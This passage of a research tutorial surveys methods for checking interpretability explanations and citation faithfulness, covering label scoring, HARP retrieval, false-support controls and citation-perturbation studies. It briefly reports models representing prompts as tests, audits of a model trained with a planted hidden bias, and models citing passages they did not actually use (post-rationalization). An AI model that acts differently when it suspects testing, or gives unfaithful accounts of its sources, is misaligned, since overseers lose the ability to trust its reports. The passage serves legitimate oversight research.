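A checker can test claims about the model's reasoning by changing the input and seeing whether the description changes as expected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with descriptions suggesting that the model represented its situation as a test. Such descriptions appeared on 26 per cent of problems in a well-known coding benchmark and in less than 1 per cent of real conversations. When the team rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same.

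The team also tested the descriptions by changing the model's activations. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the descriptions at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations. They added the difference between the two to the model's own activation, and about half the time the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead. This is evidence that the description had identified something the model was using, which comparing the description with a passage could not have shown.

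### Using a label as a search query

For a single feature, the explanation is usually a short label. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, include a way of checking labels that works like dense retrieval. They call it embedding scoring:

1. Collect some passages on which the feature is active and some on which it is not.
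2. Measure each passage's similarity to the label, with the label as the query.
3. Calculate the area under the curve (AUROC), here the chance that a random active passage is closer to the label than a random inactive one.

Take a feature labelled "heat conduction", with invented similarities:

| Passage | Feature active? | Similarity to the label |
|---|---|---|
| Copper pans spread heat evenly. | Yes | 0.80 |
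| The spoon carried the soup's warmth to her fingers. | Yes | 0.62 |
| The tiles felt cold because they drew warmth from his feet. | Yes | 0.45 |
| Copper wiring conducts electricity to the socket. | No | 0.55 |
| The oven was at 200 degrees. | No | 0.40 |
| The train left an hour late. | No | 0.20 |

Three active and three inactive passages make nine pairs. The active passage is closer to the label in eight of them. In the ninth, the inactive passage about wiring is closer than the active one about tiles. The area is therefore 8/9, or 0.89. Without the wiring passage, the area would be 6/6, or 1. The score depends heavily on the choice of inactive passages, and using ones on unrelated subjects makes a label look better than it is.

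Embedding scoring costs about $50 for 100,000 features. Two alternatives, detection and fuzzing, use a language model as the judge and cost roughly $600 to $700 with an open model. In detection, the model judges from the label whether a passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the words marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. An older method, simulation, predicts the feature's strength at every word and costs at least $3,600.

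Embedding scoring takes less compute than detection, simulation or fuzzing, but it is also less accurate. On 81 labels that people had rated, embedding scores had a correlation of 0.32 with the human ratings, compared with 0.59 for detection, 0.60 for simulation and 0.69 for fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues suggest using embedding scores to roughly separate good labels from bad ones before refining them with methods that need more compute.

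All of these scores depend on the text that activates a feature, but some features are easier to describe by what they make the model write. For example, one feature makes a model produce words about reputation, but the passages that activate it have no simple description. To test labels of this kind, the team strengthens the feature while the model writes and measures whether the label becomes easier to predict from the new text. Unlike the other scores, this intervention tests the feature's effect on the model's output.

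### Two ways for a label to be wrong

A label can cover text on which the feature is inactive, or miss text on which it is active. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, call these Type I and Type II errors. They tested labels that GPT-4 had written for single neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday" (a Type I error), and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia (a Type II error).

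The team chose 300 neuron labels that had scored at least 0.8 in simulation. On average, a neuron was active on 64 per cent of the test passages that its label covered, and the label covered 50 per cent of the test passages on which the neuron was active.

Labels with such errors can still score highly because of how the original test chose its passages. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The original test used five passages that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is about 0.5 per cent, so the test would almost never expose the error. Huang and colleagues instead had a language model write examples from the label, so that about half would contain "2001". Users of embedding scoring can likewise add passages that the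 label should cover and check whether the feature is active on them.

The team also tested whether the labels identified neurons that the model used. If certain neurons represent years, giving them their values from "The year after 2000 is" while the model reads "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. On most tasks, replacing the values of neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels changed the answers about as often as doing so for randomly chosen neurons. Neurons chosen directly by how closely their activity followed the relevant words had much more effect. GPT-4's labels lost some of what the paired text showed about the neurons.

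### How much of a score comes from the test itself

A July 2026 study examined how much label scores depend on choices that have nothing to do with the feature. For two models, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied the corpus, the random draw of passages, the model that writes the labels and the wording of the labels. They measured reliability by the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value near 1 means that features keep their scores when the test changes, and a value near 0 means that they do not. These are the results for the larger model, Apertus-8B:

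| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Random draw | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Model that writes labels | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Wording of labels | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

Average scores moved little, so readers can't see these problems in a report that gives only averages. With simulation and detection scoring, however, the ten best features in one random draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as often as expected by chance. Together, the four choices affected scores more than the design of the sparse autoencoder did, although researchers often use these scores to compare designs.

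Feature scores were unstable even between two general collections of web text, so features that respond to specialised subjects can't fully explain why scores differ between corpora.

Fuzzing agreed best with people in the earlier study but was the least reliable overall in this one. The two results are compatible if fuzzing gives sensible scores on average but unstable ones for single features. The studies also used different models and prompts. Van der Ben and colleagues did not test embedding scoring, which also depends on a sample of passages. For a single label, it would be sensible to repeat the test on several random draws and at least two corpora, and report the range of scores.

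### Searching by activation

Instead of writing a label and then testing it, a system can use an activation itself as the query. HARP, which Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, introduced in July 2026, works this way. The pair ran about 3,900 documents through a model and stored the activation at every token, along with up to 64 tokens of context on each side. This produced 26 million pairs of activation and context. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then investigates a new activation without seeing the text behind it:

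1. It retrieves the stored activations closest to the new one and reads their contexts.
2. It guesses a common theme, such as music.
3. It builds a probe for the theme, which is a direction in the space of activations, usually by averaging some of the retrieved activations.
4. It removes that direction from the activation and searches again. If the theme has disappeared from the results, it accepts the guess and looks for the next theme.

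For an activation *a* and a direction *u* of length 1, step 4 leaves *a* − (*a*·*u*)*u*. If *a* is (3, 4) and the direction for music is (1, 0), the remainder is (0, 4), and the next search finds whatever the second number represents.

Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with a sparse autoencoder and an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. HARP was better than both at finding the main concepts in legislative summaries and Wikipedia passages. The table gives results for other tasks, as area under the curve in the first two rows and as the percentage of correct answers in the rest.

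| Task | HARP | Activation oracle | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a given concept | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| The same, with only closely related text as the alternative | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Finding a secret word that a model gives hints about | 73 | 80 | 51 |
| Finding the user's gender as the model represents it | 94 | 91 | 72 |

They argue that trained tools are like a "lossy database", a compressed copy of their training text, and do not yet offer much more insight than retrieval from that text. On secret words, HARP needed only one search to come close to the oracle. A retrieval system is also easier to extend. HARP did badly on legislative summaries until the pair added a small set of other legal documents to its database, whereas a trained tool would have needed retraining.

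The results support retrieval less consistently than the paper's title suggests. To detect concepts and gender, HARP built its probes from sentences the agent wrote, not from the 26 million stored pairs. Those results show that simple probes work well, but they provide little evidence about retrieval. HARP also cannot isolate a concept unless a single direction or a small set of directions represents it.

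Earlier audits of the model with the planted Oxford study support the argument, at least for sparse autoencoders. Agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on text that included the invented documents and failed with one trained without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that sparse autoencoders are a complicated way of searching their training text.

Natural language autoencoders are harder to explain in this way. They helped agents find the root cause even though the autoencoders' training text did not contain the documents, so retrieval from that text could not have supplied the name of the study. The information came from the autoencoders' weights, which were copied from the audited model. The activation oracle that beat HARP on secret words also started as a copy of the model under study, but that copy was made before the model learned its secrets.

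Neither study compares HARP with a natural language autoencoder. A direct test would give HARP the audited model and a database of ordinary text that never mentions biases in reward models. If HARP succeeded about as often as the agents with the autoencoder, the case for training natural language autoencoders would be much weaker. If the database included the pretraining documents, HARP would probably find them quickly, but a search for "reward model" also found them quickly.

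## Measuring how often agreement is accidental

A passage can agree with an explanation by accident in two ways. It may seem to support a false claim, as the sentence about cubic centimetres did for claim (b). It may also support a true claim but have played no part in the model's output. A checker can measure how often the first happens by running false claims through the same search, and how often the second happens by changing the text the model receives and seeing whether its output changes.

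### How quickly false matches add up

Suppose each retrieved passage has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly seeming to support a false claim, and the chances are independent. The chance that at least one of *k* passages does so is

1 − 0.95ᵏ,

which is 23 per cent for 5 passages, 64 per cent for 20 and 92 per cent for 50. A judge that correctly rejects 95 per cent of irrelevant passages will therefore find support for most false claims if it reads enough of them. To keep the chance at 5 per cent with 20 passages, the judge could make only about one mistake in 390 passages.

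Requiring two supporting passages lowers the chance of accidental agreement with 20 passages from 64 to 26 per cent. It also rejects true claims that only one passage supports, and it helps little if the second passage is a copy of the first.

The passages' chances of a false match are rarely independent. If all 20 passages were copies, the chance of at least one false match would be 5 per cent. Claims also differ in how easily they attract false matches. If half of all false claims have a 10 per cent chance per passage and the other half have none, the average is still 5 per cent, but 20 passages produce false support for 44 per cent of the claims instead of 64 per cent. The formula shows why long result lists are risky, but a checker has to measure the actual rate.

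### Larger corpora

*The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2020) applies the same formula to the retriever. If a corpus has one relevant passage and *n* − 1 others, and each of the others has an independent chance *p* of scoring higher, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, which grows with the size of the corpus.

They tested this on search-engine queries by enlarging a corpus from about 10,000 passages to 8.8 million. On a 0 to 100 scale that rewards ranking the relevant passage highly, BM25's score fell from 80 to 18 and the best dense retriever's from 91 to 29. Some of the added passages may have been relevant but unlabelled, so they also tried adding random strings of letters, which cannot be relevant to any query. BM25 never ranked a random string above the relevant passage. The dense retriever did so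 for 2.1 per cent of queries with 100,000 strings added and 7.0 per cent with 100 million.

These two figures show that the assumption of independence can fail badly. If every query had the same independent risk, then with a thousand times as many strings, at least one would have outranked the relevant passage for nearly every query. Instead, false matches seem to be common for a few queries and rare for most. A checker therefore can't measure the rate on a small corpus and use the formula to predict it for a large one.

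Later tests also found that dense retrieval gets worse as a corpus grows. In *When More Documents Hurt RAG*, Subedi, Abdelaty and Sheshappanavar (2026) enlarged a transport department's collection from 54 to 1,128 documents while keeping the same 32 queries and the documents that answered them. The share of the first ten results that came from the right documents fell from 76 to 28 per cent. *FormBench* (2026) reports that the scores of ten retrieval models on patents fell by 31 to 82 per cent as the number of distracting passages rose from about 23,000 to 749,000.

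In *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), BM25 improved when the corpus grew to 9.8 million documents, while dense retrievers got worse. The benchmark counts every unlabelled document as irrelevant, which exaggerates the decline. But a model's accuracy with one dense retriever also fell, from 10.4 to 7.1 per cent.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to checking an explanation. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, they checked the same 193 claims against collections of about 50 Wikipedia passages and then against 20.8 million passages.

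| Type of claim | Correct verdicts, about 50 passages | Correct verdicts, 20.8 million passages |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia has evidence | 101 of 128 | 101 of 128 |
| Labelled "not enough information" | 49 of 65 | 14 of 65 |

The larger corpus did no overall harm on claims for which evidence existed. On the 65 claims labelled as having no evidence, 48 of the 51 errors were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted". The small collections had contained nothing on the subject of 39 of these claims, which left the judge little to misread. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the retrieved passages justified the new verdicts, and some of the labels may be wrong.

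### Three controls

The most direct control is to alter the claims to make them false, then put these control claims through the same search and judge as the originals. *SciClaimHunt* (2025) describes two ways to make false claims from true scientific ones. A language model can write the opposite of the claim, or a program can change its numbers.

The starting claim has to be true. Swapping steel and wood makes claim (a) false but claim (b) true. For claim (b), a checker could instead use false comparisons of the same form, such as "copper has a higher specific heat capacity than water". Absurd claims make poor controls because few texts resemble them, so the measured rate will be too low.

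*JuryProbe* (2026) shows why the control is needed. A panel of model judges with access to reference text accepted all 300 true claims and 42 of 300 corrupted ones (14 per cent). An earlier version of the analysis reported a rate of zero for corrupted claims because a simulation had filled in the correct answers in place of the panel's verdicts. The reference text did not mention the added falsehoods, so a judge that looked only for conflicts could miss them.

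A second control shuffles passages between questions, so the judge reads each claim with passages retrieved for another claim. If it still answers "supports", the judge has misread the passages or relied on its own knowledge. The passages should come from the same subject as the claim. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) found that GPT-3.5's accuracy on science questions fell from 67 per cent with no evidence to 53 per cent with another question's evidence, and that evidence from a different field had less effect. A passage on the same subject may happen to support the claim, so a person should read the passages that the judge accepts.

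The third control is a second corpus compiled from different sources. A chance match is less likely to appear in both, though a widespread mistake may well. A stricter version uses a corpus that cannot contain real support. For example, if the claim is that something happened in 2026, a checker could search text archived before that year, where any support would almost certainly be accidental.

| Control | What changes | What it measures | Main weakness |
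|---|---|---|---|
| Control claims | The claim | False support from the whole procedure | Artificial errors may differ from a model's real ones |
| Shuffled passages | The passages | Errors by the judge | Shuffled passages resemble the claim less than retrieved ones do |
| Second corpus | The corpus | Whether support depends on one collection | Both collections may copy the same source |

### The false-support rate from 200 claims

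The false-support rate is the share of control claims for which the whole procedure reports support. To measure it, a checker can take 200 true claims like those the model makes, alter each to make it false, and run the altered claims with the same queries, number of passages, judge and rule for combining labels. If the procedure reports support for 18 of the 200, the rate is 9 per cent.

The Wilson interval gives the uncertainty. For a rate *p* from *n* claims, its ends are

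(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With *p* = 0.09 and *n* = 200, the interval runs from 5.8 to 13.8 per cent. Even if none of the 200 found support, the true rate could be as high as 1.9 per cent.

In the earlier example with Bayes' rule, with a false-support rate of 9 per cent, finding support raised the probability of a claim from 0.60 to 0.94. Across the interval for that rate, the raised probability ranges from 0.91 to 0.96, so 200 control claims are enough here, though too few to distinguish between two judges with rates of 9 and 12 per cent.

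The formula assumes the claims are independent. If the 200 come from 50 explanations with four claims each, claims from the same explanation may tend to succeed or fail together. If they always do, the 200 claims provide only as much information as 50 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 4 to 20 per cent.

A cluster bootstrap allows for this. A program draws 50 explanations at random, with repeats allowed, and calculates the rate for their claims. It does this about 2,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

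### Citations to passages the model did not use

A low false-support rate shows that support is good evidence of truth, but it doesn't show what led the model to its answer. A passage that a checker retrieves after the model answers cannot have influenced the answer, unless the model saw it in training. If the model received passages with the question and cited one, it may or may not have used that passage to reach its answer.

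Wallat and colleagues propose two tests of whether a correct citation is also faithful. The first changes the relevant information in the cited document, which should change the model's statement or the evidence it relies on. The second adds irrelevant documents, which should not change the citation if the answer stays the same.

The second test used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, copied it into another document and asked the question again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12 per cent of the time if that document had been chosen at random (116 of 936 cases), 57 per cent if the model had classed it as relevant but not cited it, and 55 per cent if the model had cited it for something else.

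Wallat and colleagues treat these citations as signs of post-rationalization (answering from memory and citing afterwards). They acknowledge that the test assumes the added text does not change how the model produces its answer. They did not measure how often the model would have cited the same documents without the added phrase.

### Moving a citation with four words

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added that comparison. Their study, from September 2026, used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and about 500 questions from each of four datasets. The test has four steps:

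1. The model answers a question from five passages and ends each sentence with one citation.
2. A program takes the four consecutive words of a sentence that contain the most characters and adds them to the end of a passage that the sentence did not cite.
3. The model answers again from the altered passages. The originally cited passage is still there, unchanged.
4. The program finds the sentence in the new answer that best matches the old one and checks whether it cites the altered passage.

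In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary.

The table gives results for two kinds of altered passage. The first two result columns count only citations attached to the matching sentence, and the last two count citations anywhere in the answer.

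| Dataset | Uncited passage, words added | Uncited passage, no words added | Passage cited for another sentence, words added | Passage cited for another sentence, no words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | 58 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 0 of 319 | 97 of 123 | 123 of 123 |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 0 of 433 | 50 of 61 | 61 of 61 |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 0 of 864 | 558 of 623 | 623 of 623 |

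On NQ, a set of questions from Google searches, adding four words moved 14 per cent of the citations (interval 10.4 to 17.8 per cent). The effect was much smaller on RAGTruth, which uses web pages instead of Wikipedia.

The model cited passages that it had already cited for another sentence 79 to 90 per cent of the time. This rate alone is not evidence of unfaithful citation, because the test selected passages that were already in the answer's citations. The rate without the added words was therefore 100 per cent, and adding them lowered it. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations on the matching sentence, they found a real effect of 11 to 20 percentage points, though only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

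In a third version, they replaced an uncited passage with one from another question before adding the words. The model might have cited the replacement even without the added words, so they ran it again without them. In those runs, only 17 of 7,625 citations across all the models in the study went to the replacement passage. With the words added, the Qwen model cited it for 2 to 11 per cent of its sentences.

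The zeros for uncited passages follow from the design. Removing the four words restores the original input, which should produce the original answer, and that answer did not cite the passage for that sentence. Khan and Bhuyan confirmed that the inputs matched but did not rerun the model. Identical inputs do not always produce identical outputs, even with settings meant to remove randomness. When Pavlíček and colleagues sent a different model the same 293 requests a second time, 20 verdicts changed. Even when a control should give zero, it would be worth running it on a small sample.

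The control is zero for uncited passages, so it does not explain why 14 per cent is so much lower than the 57 per cent that Wallat and colleagues found. The studies used different models. Wallat and colleagues also counted only answers in which the copied phrase reappeared, whereas Khan and Bhuyan counted every case because the four words reappeared in 60 to 74 per cent of answers even when nothing had been added.

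### Search agents trained by reinforcement learning

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, which are models trained to look things up before answering. All three started from the same Qwen model and were trained with reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers. The table shows the percentage of citations that moved to an uncited passage after the words were added.

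| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The training did not make citations detectably more faithful. The only statistically significant change was a 3.0-point increase for R-Search on RAGTruth (interval 1.2 to 4.8), which was a change for the worse. Khan and Bhuyan estimate that the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of about 7 points, so it could have missed smaller improvements. On RAGTruth, the rate could not have fallen by 7 points because it started at 2.9 per cent.

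The study has several other limits:

- The agents normally run their own searches, but here they received five fixed passages. Search-R1 answered "I don't know" to 52 per cent of QAMPARI questions, compared with 37 per cent for the original model, so the tests covered different sets of questions.
- No comparison model had the same further training without reinforcement learning, so the study cannot isolate its effect.
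- Search-R1 had trained on questions from NQ.
- The added words always came at the end of a passage, and the position may affect which passage a model cites.
- All the results come from one base model, one prompt and questions in English.

The meaning of a moved citation is also open to dispute. The altered passage contains words from the answer, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan did not read a sample of cases to see how often this explanation fits.

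*Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that ran their own searches. A language model judged whether the agents' reasoning made proper use of the retrieved text. On questions that need several facts, Search-R1 scored 0.56 and ReSearch 0.59 out of 1. Adding a reward for faithful reasoning raised this score by about 14 per cent over a comparable version of Search-R1. The judging could check whether the reasoning agreed with the text, but it could not establish that the text had caused the reasoning.

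### Changing the fact in the passage

A moved citation shows that the choice of citation depends on matching words, but not where the answer came from. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) reports evidence from inside a model that the citation can come from a separate process that runs alongside the one producing the answer.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) test the source of the answer more directly in *Cited but Unused*. They replace a value, usually a date, with a false one throughout the passages and ask the question again. The model used the passages if it gives the false value, and answered from memory if it gives the original. Across six models, 1.2 to 15.7 per cent of the answers they could classify came from memory. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B was 8.2 per cent, and all 35 of its answers from memory had a citation.

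An entailment classifier did no better than chance at identifying which answers the model had given from memory, even though the altered passages no longer contained the values in those answers. The task would be even harder in ordinary use, because the passage and the model's memory usually agree.

The measured rate depends on the details of the test. With Qwen2.5-7B, moving a date by 2 to 5 years gave a rate of 4.6 per cent, while moving it by 120 to 200 years gave 16.3 per cent, perhaps because the model was more likely to reject an implausible date. An earlier version of the test changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could read the true value in a title. This error roughly doubled the measured rates.

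A model's ability to answer without a passage is weak evidence that it ignored the passage when given one. Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value for 220 of the answers. For 191 of these, it still gave the false value when the altered passages contained it.

For the spoon explanation, a checker could give the model a table of conductivities, then swap the values for steel and wood and ask the question again. If the model repeated claim (a) and cited the altered table, the citation would be unfaithful. If it reversed the claim, that would show the table had influenced it, at least in that test.

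### How models treat lucky evidence

Kim, Kim and Thorne tested how models respond to what they call coincidental evidence, an explanation that reaches the right answer through a guess, a vague memory or faulty reasoning. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o three sets of questions with different kinds of evidence and asked both models how confident they were. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy on 200 questions per set, with its average stated confidence in brackets, on a scale from 0 to 1.

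| Questions | No evidence | Sound evidence | Coincidental evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 73% (0.93) | 91.5% (0.99) | 88% (0.90) |
| Trivia | 94% (0.92) | 96% (0.93) | 99% (0.90) |
| Mathematics | 24% (0.92) | 97% (0.99) | 54% (0.83) |

The models often took the right answer from unreliable evidence. GPT-3.5 answered 84 per cent of the mathematics questions correctly after reading faulty reasoning and 8 per cent with no evidence. Its confidence was almost as high with faulty reasoning as with sound reasoning (0.988 against 0.998). GPT-4o's lower confidence in mathematics suggests that it sometimes detected the faults. But across models and datasets, coincidental evidence did not significantly change stated confidence. Confidence was slightly higher than with no evidence on two other measures, based on word probabilities and repeated answers.

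The coincidental evidence always contained the right answer, so models benefited from relying on it. The experiment does not show how they would treat a wrong guess, and it tested only two models, both from 2024. Still, a judge's confidence is a poor substitute for control claims, because Kim and colleagues found that it barely distinguished an explanation that was right by luck from no evidence.

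### What to report

Readers need enough detail to judge how much weight to give a supporting passage. The example below is for claim (b), and its search and control figures are invented.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, date and size | An encyclopedia from March 2026 with 20 million passages, and a table of constants |
| Queries | Exact wording, including failed attempts | One neutral, one supporting and one opposing query, with no rewording |
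| Number of passages | How many the search returned and the judge read | 20 per query, or 47 after removing duplicates |
| Judge | Person or model, version, instructions and error rates | A named model, tested on 100 passages labelled by two people |
| Controls | Counts and intervals | 18 of 200 control claims found support (9%, interval 6 to 14%) |
| Contrary passages | The deciding text and its source | The table gives 0.50 J/(g·K) for steel and 2.4 for wood |

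If a model is the judge, the report should also include how many times the model ran, how often its verdicts changed, and what the verdicts were before and after any automatic rules are applied. In one test by Pavlíček and colleagues, rules meant to block unsupported verdicts changed 24 of 293 verdicts to "not enough information", and 10 of those 24 had been correct.

Contradicting passages belong in the report even when supporting ones outnumber them. The two values in the table are enough to refute claim (b), even though twenty web pages might seem to support it.
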